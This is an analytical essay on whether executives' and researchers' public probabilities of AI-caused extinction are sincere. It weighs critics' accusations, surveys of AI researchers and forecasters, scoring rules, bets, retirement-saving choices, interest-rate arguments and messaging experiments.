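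In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open models. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as calling this "a weapon for lobbyists". But he told the same newspaper that he supported "thoughtful regulation", according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

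That same week, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a post reproduced by DailyAI that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment". He told Hinton and Bengio only that they were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. LeCun therefore accepted that an academic's warning could serve a company's interests without the academic taking part in the lobbying.

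The critics could point to Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, in which he proposed a government agency to license the most capable models. In 2025 they turned to Anthropic. Its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

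Anthropic had a good answer to the charge that it wanted regulation to keep out start-ups. The main state law it supported that year, California's SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company trying to keep out small competitors would be unlikely to support a law that spares them its heaviest duties. Anthropic might still gain from the law if it already did most of what the law requires and its large rivals didn't.

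OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI's opposition is hard to explain if Altman had signed the extinction statement a year earlier to bring in rules that only large companies could meet.

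The financial analyst Gil Luria gave the Los Angeles Times an explanation that could cover both years. He said Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like, which would let them prevent competition. On this view, they would oppose rules written by others and support their own. That may be true, but it makes the charge very hard to refute, because either supporting or opposing a rule can be taken as evidence that a company wants regulation that favors it.

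Amodei's proposals of September 2026 are consistent with both self-interest and sincere belief. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators into the company whatever its rivals did. But it won't slow down alone, and thezvi reads its prospectus to mean that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. An industry-wide slowdown would suit a leading company that wants to keep its lead. It is also what Amodei would ask for if he sincerely believed that a more reckless rival would overtake him.

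### From a motive to an accusation

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has suggested at least four motives for the warnings. In June 2025 he said that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it", according to Fortune (2025). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning* reported Anthropic's objection that he was putting words in Amodei's mouth. In September 2026 he told CBS that AI leaders were really asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have", rather than for more laws. This is close to the opposite of the regulatory capture charge, which is that companies want new rules. In the same interview he said the motive might be political or "just attention-grabbing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, noted that he has also hinted that some of the talk is meant to bring business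 to cybersecurity companies.

Huang gave his reasoning in the CBS interview, which Hong (2026) quotes at length in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He said that such claims from such people made "no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and then that he didn't know what their motives were. He inferred that the speakers were insincere from his belief that the number was wrong, but people can sincerely believe things that make no sense to him.

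Other critics don't go as far. Shendruk wrote that when AI insiders warn of extinction, "it's a safe bet that someone's benefiting from the hype", but her main argument is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", with no data behind it. Hubinger could agree with that and still believe his own 10% estimate. LeCun went further than Shendruk in June 2023, when he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

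| Critic | Does the speaker benefit? | Is the speaker insincere? | Is the number wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serazio | yes | not necessarily | not necessarily; "the risks can be real" |
| Seymour, in Jacobin | yes | no | yes |
| Shendruk | very probably | no claim | it has no data behind it |
| LeCun, 2023 | yes, if they run AI companies | yes, if they run AI companies | yes |
| Huang, 2026 | yes, though he can't say how | yes | yes |

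Only LeCun and Huang accuse anyone of stating a higher figure than he or she believes, and neither cited a private remark or document in which an executive gave a lower one. Their only evidence is that executives have a motive to exaggerate. That doesn't show who is insincere, because every head of an AI company has the same motive, including those who believe what they say. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is more careful. The writer thinks the percentages are close to bullshitting, but warns fellow critics that "they're just trying to scare us" is too comfortable a reply.

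### Who gains from a low figure?

The critics' own interests deserve the same suspicion. When Sacks defended start-ups, he was a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists profit from them. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* points out that when LeCun attacked rules on open models, he worked for Meta, which relied on such models. Gizmodo's *Meta's AI guy* described his message as a strategy too, in which Meta tells regulators that AI isn't impressive enough to need new laws.

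Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the privacy software company Surfshark, said in TechRadar's *Stop worrying about an AI apocalypse* that the extinction debate was "clearly a marketing move" and that people should worry about deepfake fraud and scams instead. Surfshark sells anti-scam tools, and the article includes a box advertising them.

Many investors, including those who have lent money to build data centres, need the low figure to be right, or at least need governments to believe it. Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power, by thezvi's count. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, warned in September that the leases and debts for AI infrastructure would remain even if demand grew more slowly.

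Nvidia has the most obvious interest, because it sells the chips. It was the world's most valuable company when Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0%. The week before, its shares had fallen 3.3% in one day because other executives wanted to slow down. Huang's business is at least as good a reason to doubt his 0% as Amodei's is to doubt his 25%.

Huang's interests are mixed, however. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, notes that stronger defences against rogue AI agents would also need chips. On 28 September Nvidia launched a safety platform, part of which runs on Nvidia hardware and can stop an agent that tries to leave its permitted area. The company said the platform could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Nvidia can therefore make money from moderate fear of AI as long as customers think more equipment will solve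 the problem, but it loses if people become frightened enough to stop building AI.

Nvidia also owns part of Anthropic, whose warnings Huang distrusts. According to Digiday, Nvidia had invested roughly $10 billion in Anthropic by November 2025, a few months after Huang accused Amodei of wanting AI for himself. In January, Huang called Anthropic's model Claude "incredible". If talk of extinction raises Anthropic's value, Nvidia's shareholders profit too.

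## Do surveys, bets and personal choices match the public figures?

Motives alone can't show who is misstating their beliefs, so it is more useful to compare public figures with what people say anonymously, what they say when paid to be accurate, and what they do with their own money. Public figures should be higher than this evidence suggests if speakers generally overstate their probabilities, and lower if they understate them.

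### What researchers say in surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run four since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They paid respondents around $50 regardless of their answers, and the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

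The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The organisers randomly gave some respondents a version with a deadline of 100 years, and the median was again 5%, with a mean of 14.4%. Others estimated the chance that people's *inability to control* AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10% and their mean was 19.4%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways that AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The wording probably raised the answers, so a few words can double a median without anyone deliberately misstating their beliefs.

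Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the newest survey round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question had doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump that far when only a few change their minds. In 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question, and in the new survey 51% did so across all three versions. The answers date from December 2024, so Coxon's post and the panic that followed can't have influenced them.

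The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, has used smaller groups. In summer 2022 it held a tournament for specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the 169 participants discussed 59 questions in teams and tried to persuade one another. FRI defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

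The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has a current panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years (FRI, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The published results give separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress and don't include a question about extinction.

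| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | December 2024 | the same | 10% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI specialists | 2022 | the same | 3% |
| FRI's expert panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
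| FRI's expert panel | 2026 | the same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

Hinton's general range of 10% to 20% is typical of answers to the AI Impacts surveys but far above the superforecasters' estimates. On *Newsnight*, he endorsed 10% after Hubinger had said "more than 10%". That figure is more pessimistic than a 10% answer in the surveys, because it was for the death of everyone within a decade, while the survey question also covered disempowerment and had no deadline. A researcher who answered 10% in the survey might give 2% for the outcome Hubinger described.

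### Why famous speakers and survey medians can differ

None of these studies asked the same people the same question both under their names and anonymously. They compare different groups, so a gap between a famous speaker's estimate and a median doesn't by itself show that the speaker is shading their real view. The speaker may just have an unusual opinion.

Journalists don't choose whom to quote at random. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 26% of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three extinction questions gave at least 25%. That is about 390 researchers, so reporters could find many figures as high as Amodei's without anyone inflating their estimate. They could find just as many low figures. The people the public hears from most about AI risk are also largely people who chose to work on it, and their colleagues give similar figures when surveyed as a group. The 59 attendees of a 2026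 summit of AI safety leaders who estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 gave a median of 25%.

Self-selected audiences can give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had come to an event about AI risk at Harvard. Before the event began, they answered a question nearly identical to AI Impacts' main one, and their mean answer was 50.5%. They had little to gain from exaggerating on a questionnaire, so most of them probably thought the danger was high, which would also explain why they came.

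The AI Impacts surveys could suffer from the same problem, since most of the people invited didn't reply. When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of an "AI-doomer".

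Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in the *FAQ* that 95% of people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have left in disgust at the questions on extinction. She knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that they might be a tenth of those who didn't respond, though she doubts there are so many. Even that many would make little difference. Suppose that about 1,700 of the 20,000 people invited stayed away because they thought the risk was negligible, and that everyone else would have answered as the respondents did. About half of the respondents gave 5% or more, so the share among everyone invited would be

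0.50 × (20,000 − 1,700) / 20,000 = 46%

and the median would be slightly below 5%. Superforecasters' figures are so much lower that people like Dietterich can't account for the difference.

Grace also checked respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5%, so the result is unlikely to have come from worried people being more eager to take part. But some of these respondents couldn't remember ever having thought about the subject, which raises a doubt about the number. They may have written 5% to mean "small, but I wouldn't rule it out", and might have written 0.1% if someone had first asked them to compare the danger with other unlikely events.

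Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented among the people AI Impacts surveys, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. Coxon says these researchers are the most frightened in private, and a survey that mostly misses them can't show whether he was right.

The low figures from FRI's experts don't seem to come from a general reluctance to sound alarming. The same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. Many forecasters think a bad accident is far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

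### How much does anonymity help?

Anonymity removes some reasons to misstate a probability, because nobody can mock a respondent for a high figure and her employer can't punish her for it. She could still inflate her answer to influence the published result, but with 1,489 respondents, writing 100% when she believed 10% would raise the mean by only about 0.06 percentage points.

The University of Queensland (2026) collected three rounds of anonymous answers from AI risk experts and published only group results, partly to limit the influence of the experts' individual interests. In a chart of some of the results, Scribner reports a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. The experts were probably thinking of events far less severe than extinction, because they also put catastrophic harm from false information at 12.8%. The 21.5% figure therefore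 does not confirm that experts are more frightened in private.

Some people feel the pressure even when their names are hidden. The commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* who admitted giving low figures in conversation also described answering an earlier survey that they believed was anonymous. The commenter gave 65% to outcomes that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, and felt uneasy about making the community look weird. The answer was honest, but a slightly more anxious person might have written 40%.

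### Paying people to be accurate

Anonymity gives people less reason to misstate a probability, but it doesn't encourage them to think hard about it. Forecasting tournaments often use money to encourage careful thought. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their real credence. The best known is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

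Suppose a researcher's credence in some event is 30%, and she states the figure f. Her expected penalty is

0.30 × (1 − f)² + 0.70 × f²

If she believes 30% and states 30%, her expected penalty is 0.30 × 0.49 + 0.70 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she states 10% instead, it is 0.30 × 0.81 + 0.70 × 0.01, or 0.25. Stating 50% also gives 0.25. The extra expected penalty always equals the square of the difference between what she states and what she believes, here 0.20² or 0.04, so she does best by stating what she believes.

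The calculation assumes that someone will collect the penalty either way. If the event is human extinction, nobody will. She can be penalised only if humanity survives, and her expected penalty shrinks to

0.70 × f²

which is lowest when f is zero. A rule that rewarded honesty about the weather now rewards her for saying that extinction is impossible. She would also have to wait until 2100 to be paid for a forecast about this century.

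Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had lowered their figures to get better scores. Astral Codex Ten disagrees, because most of the prizes were for other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events that might precede extinction. On the extinction questions, FRI mostly relied on people with good records to give their honest impressions. Forecasters also had little to gain by understating their beliefs, since the difference in score would be tiny and seventy-odd years away. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% would have a Brier penalty of 0.0009, and a forecast of 0.4% would have almost none.

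### Paying people to predict each other

FRI also gave prizes for guessing what other participants would say. This technique, called *reciprocal scoring*, is meant for questions that nobody can settle in time. Organisers form two groups and reward the members of each for predicting the other group's median forecast, so they can pay everyone as soon as both groups have answered.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked later. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers and some to predict the events themselves under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why the method can work. People who must match each other without talking look for an answer that stands out,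 and if they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer stands out.

But the method rewards guessing the consensus, whether or not it is right. Suppose our researcher still has a credence of 30% and expects the other group's median to be 3%. If her penalty is the square of her answer's distance from that median, she expects a penalty of 0.27², or about 0.073, for stating her own belief and none for stating 3%, so she writes 3%. If members of the other group reason the same way about her group, both groups may settle on 3% even though most members privately believe 10%.

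This makes reciprocal scoring a poor way to detect shading. The most obvious clue to what others will say about AI is what they already say in public. If experts have all been lowering their public figures to seem sensible, a participant who wants the prize should predict the lowered figure. The results would then reproduce the shading and appear to confirm the public figures.

The tournament suggests that both superforecasters and AI specialists stated what they thought, although at least one group must have been badly wrong. They spent months hearing each other's arguments, and their median probabilities of extinction still differed by a factor of eight. People who cared only about matching a consensus would probably have moved closer together.

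In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what the panel would later say about how fast AI had progressed, but it at first mistakenly presented the answers as the probability of that progress itself. It revised the report after criticism, according to a reader's updates under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A person might think rapid progress unlikely but expect most of her colleagues to say it had happened, or the reverse.

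Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the technique as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. That is sensible, since a good record on questions that do resolve at least shows that someone's forecasts deserve attention, though it wouldn't show that she was sincere about extinction.

### A bet on the end of the world

A bet is usually a good test of sincerity, because people who bet on something they don't believe expect to lose money. But someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't enjoy her winnings if she is right. In January 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 immediately, so that Yudkowsky could spend it before any catastrophe. If AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

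In effect Caplan made him a loan, which doubles in 13 years at an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation. What the bet reveals about Yudkowsky's credence therefore depends on what else he could have done. If he could earn 2% above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. Taking the bet would then be worthwhile if

200 × (1 − p) < 129

or if he put the probability p of doom by 2030 above about 35%. If his alternative was to borrow at 5.5% above inflation, he would have broken even at a probability of zero. Caplan's side is just as ambiguous. He could have believed the chance was 30% and still expected a profit at the lower rate.

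The sum was also tiny. Both men are well-known writers, and the publicity was surely worth more than $100 to each. Yudkowsky has joked that he took the bet partly to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets, so that the world would still be here in 2030. The bet fits Yudkowsky's belief that AI may soon kill everyone, but it would also fit if he thought this much less likely and liked arguing in public.

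A larger bet would be more convincing but is hard to arrange, because the person who expects doom has to be able to repay a large sum if she is wrong. If she keeps enough money to do that, she gets little benefit from having it early, and if she spends it, her opponent may never be repaid. Ordinary loans have the same difficulty. Daniel Kokotajlo has said that because of his views on AI his family hasn't hurried to pay off its student loans, and that he bought his car with the longest loan he could get. Both choices make sense if the world may end before the final payment, but also for anyone whose investments earn more than the loan costs.

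Bets about less drastic events, such as a doubling of unemployment, are easier to settle because both sides will be alive. But they are weaker evidence of what people believe about extinction, because someone who expects AI to seize power suddenly may agree with a sceptic about everything that happens beforehand.

### Soares and his retirement account

Conduct can reveal a belief when someone who didn't hold that belief would lose a lot by acting the same way. Economists call this a *costly signal*. Kokotajlo was willing to lose his OpenAI shares, and Coxon left before his own shares vested. Both choices are costly signals, at least of caring more about speaking or leaving than about the money.

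In October 2026, when asked whether humans might be gone in ten years, Nate Soares answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today. He said he doesn't save for retirement and hasn't added to his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for about ten years.

His behavior is at least consistent with the probability he states. If the chance of extinction within ten years is 50% and the risk is the same each year, humanity has a 93.3% chance of surviving each year. Each dollar he invests at 5% a year then gives him an expected 1.05 × 0.933, or $0.98, of usable money after one year, a loss of 2%. Many people in his position would still save something, because being old and poor is so unpleasant, but saving nothing isn't unreasonable.

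This is much weaker evidence than it first appears. The account dates from his time at Google, which he left in 2014, and people generally can't keep paying into a former employer's 401(k). His statement that he doesn't save for retirement at all matters more, but the public can't check it. Even if it is true, he may not have given up much. He may have spent the money on things he enjoyed, or expected to live on other assets or keep working. Many people who don't expect a catastrophe also neglect their pensions. He was also promoting his book, and "I do not save for retirement" is a memorable way to convey its message.

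Someone who expects AI to go well could also stop saving. On 29 October Elon Musk posted that saving for the distant future is "pointless with the advent of super-intelligent abundance", as Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is 'Pointless'* reports. Musk thinks AI will make everyone so rich that their savings won't matter. So if we know only that someone stopped saving because of AI, we can infer that they expect enormous changes soon, but not whether they expect to survive them.

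### What interest rates can tell us

In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this ambiguity in an argument about financial markets. Investors would have less reason to save if they expected AI to kill everyone soon, or if they expected it to make everyone rich, because an extra dollar would then be worth less to them later. In both cases people would want to lend less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise.

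Economists often describe this with a simple formula for the real interest rate r, the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + h + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the expected growth of their income, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Suppose that impatience is 0.5% a year and γ is 1. The formula then gives these rates for a ten-year loan:

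| What investors expect | Yearly extinction risk | Yearly growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No great change | 0% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 1.0% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 50% chance of extinction within ten years | 6.7% | 1% | 8.2% |
| AI makes the economy boom, and nobody dies | 0% | 10% | 10.5% |

When Chow and his co-authors wrote, American 30-year government bonds paid less than 2% above inflation. They concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 years. Their argument is strong against the idea that investors in general had accepted Soares's figure, but weaker against 10%, because one percentage point is small compared with the effects of government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks. In 2025 the same bonds paid more than 2% above inflation, which increased government borrowing could easily explain.

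Low rates could also persist if investors had never thought seriously about extinction, or if the few who had couldn't profit from their fears. An investor who bets that interest rates will rise benefits only if other investors come to share her fears while there is still time to spend the winnings. She gains nothing if AI kills everyone without much warning.

The argument is about the beliefs of people who trade bonds, and they are mostly not the people stating a p(doom). If every employee of Anthropic and OpenAI sincerely believed Hubinger's 10% and borrowed as much as a bank would lend them, they would barely affect a market worth tens of trillions of dollars. Their personal finances would be better evidence of what they believe, but even those might look normal. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade lowers the expected return on savings by only about one percentage point a year,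 so a researcher who believes it should probably keep paying into her pension.

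## Does raising or lowering the figure persuade people?

People who raise or lower their stated probability of AI catastrophe, or advise others to, generally assume that doing so persuades people. There is little evidence that it does, and most of that evidence is about the choice of words and topics, not the number.

### Soares's case for speaking bluntly

Leahy and Alfour objected to deflating the figure because they thought it dishonest. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that it also fails to persuade. He wrote that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and then treat it as shameful, but are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker talks about it as an obvious and serious threat.

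He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The guests softened their message, and the boldest of them said only that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official, who was already more frightened than they had dared to sound, replied that superintelligence could wipe everyone out, and that this might start within three years.

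Most of his evidence came from people who had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, such as Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, also mostly responded well.

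Soares was open about how this evidence was filtered. Famous strangers rarely answered his emails. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some of them praised the book privately. He also couldn't share much of what he had heard at dinners like the one he described. He was asking his readers to preorder the book, so he had a reason to present its reception as a turning point.

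The endorsements show that some people with reputations to protect will publicly support a blunt warning. This matters because a large part of the case for understating the probability is the fear that nobody will. The endorsements can't show that a milder book would have done worse, because nobody sent one to the same people.

His argument also doesn't support inflating the figure. He used "courage" to mean naming what one believes to be the real problem in plain language, and he told a critic that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. Another commenter, who didn't share his view that superintelligence would kill everyone, agreed with the advice and said it would work equally well for someone who thought only that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

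### Would blunter wording have saved SB 1047?

Soares had given his advice to friends who helped draft SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. He told them to say explicitly that AI could cause human extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. They chose more moderate language. The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

One of the drafters concluded that Soares had been wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a little more watering down might have saved it. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put America behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would protect large technology companies from new competitors. Both talked about AI as if it were an ordinary young industry, so in his view the message about extinction had never reached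 them. He also thought it was suspicious for the bill's supporters to ask for annual safety reports if they really expected everyone to die.

He admitted that the veto didn't settle the matter, because each of them could explain it. The drafter later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people in Washington would accept, but added that a blunt message that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

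Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the drafter's side in the comments. He thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and he asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied for the veto surely would not have. He also believed that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable, whereas Soares credited courage.

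Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had told the drafters his version would be less likely to pass, but would improve the public conversation and do more good if it did pass. He allowed that this memory might be hindsight. So he and Shlegeris may have agreed about the bill's chances and disagreed about its purpose. Someone who wants a particular law this year has a better case for mild language than someone who wants the public to understand the danger by the end of the decade. A speaker who defends shading her estimate as effective ought to say which goal she has in mind.

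### Numbers that sound absurd

Shlegeris also objected to speakers acting as if a strange claim were obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or doesn't know how many people disagree, and they find it harder to say that they aren't convinced. He admitted that someone had criticised one of his own talks for this. He recommended stating one's fears plainly while making clear which parts the listener might reasonably doubt.

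A high enough number may cause the same trouble by itself. One critic of MIRI, the institute where Soares and Yudkowsky work, warned that a probability above 99% sounds crazy whether or not it is right, and could discredit everyone else who worries about AI. He wanted MIRI to say that experts are completely split, so nobody knows that superintelligence is safe. A MIRI staff member replied that "we're really not sure" is a bad thing to say if you are sure. The critic answered, fairly, that reporting the range of expert opinion is honest as long as the speaker doesn't present it as her own view. But if an interviewer asks for her own probability, reporting that range doesn't answer the question.

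Low numbers can also fail to persuade people. Commenters on Soares's essay said that the public often hears appeals like "this is very unlikely, but it would be so terrible that you must act", and has learned to ignore them. Some readers already believed that effective altruists were using this trick. Soares agreed that such appeals do damage when they come from people who think the danger is substantial. A campaigner who puts the risk at about 90% has written that many people he talks to would accept superintelligence if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, but very few would accept 90%.

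Psychologists who study advice have found something that bears on this. In experiments published in 2004, Ilan Yaniv asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimate and let them revise. They gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own first answer. If p(doom) works the same way, a listener who starts at 5% will discount 95% more heavily than 20%. But that doesn't make 20% the more persuasive figure. Suppose she gives the 20% a weight of 0.3. Her new estimate is

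5% + 0.3 × (20% − 5%) = 9.5%

To end up at 9.5% after hearing 95%, the listener needs to give that figure a weight of only 0.05, because 0.05 × 90 is also 4.5 points. The speaker who says 95% can therefore lose five-sixths of her credibility and still move the listener just as far. This may hurt her later if the listener stops trusting her on other subjects.

### What happened when researchers tested the messages

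The largest experiments on extinction warnings tested a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people online for three studies of 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800. All were American except for 1,500 British participants in the second study. Some read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed only in content.

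The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. An adjusted p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference that large, after allowing for the many hypotheses the study tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
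| the same | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| the same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| the same | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How large the impact of immediate harm would be | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| the same | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The warnings had a small effect. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by a single point and the rest not moving. There was no consistent sign of distraction, and people in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But the clearest effects are on "capability", an item that Hoes and Gilardi themselves suspected of mixing up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone can come away thinking that AI *could* destroy humanity without thinking it any more likely that it will.

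Two less rigorous studies did ask for a probability before and after. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young describe an informal poll of about 570 Americans in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). Each participant stated a p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments and stated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their figure, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. In an earlier round, where the arguments came with counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their figure as raised it.

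One of the eleven texts was a dummy arguing only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. So some people were rating how well a text was written, or clicking more or less at random, and a one-point shift in this data means very little.

In the other study, the one from Harvard, people who came to hear Soares already put the risk at about 50%. They heard a 13-minute talk and a longer conversation in which the moderator raised counterarguments, followed by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate rose by six points among the 89 people who answered both before and after. A third of them raised their estimates and 7% lowered them. Among those who knew only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten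 who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

This gives Soares some support, since he didn't soften his message and few people recoiled from it. But he was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and no comparison group heard a gentler talk or no talk at all. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people may also give the answer they think is expected, even on an anonymous form. And this audience chose to attend a talk about everyone dying, so its reactions are a poor test of whether blunt words alienate sceptics.

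### Changing the subject instead of the number

Campaigners have mostly tested which dangers to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18, and asked which gave the strongest and weakest reasons to take an action such as signing a petition. Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. The team suggested that people push away reminders of death and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

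People had to rank the messages, so the method doesn't show whether the extinction messages changed anyone's mind, or even whether people disliked them. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single odd one could distort the theme's average. One about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

That result is compatible with a poll that seems to suggest the opposite. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, respondents rated extinction, along with the replacement of humans, among the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. Someone may agree that extinction would be an excellent reason to stop and still be more likely to write to her representative about her job.

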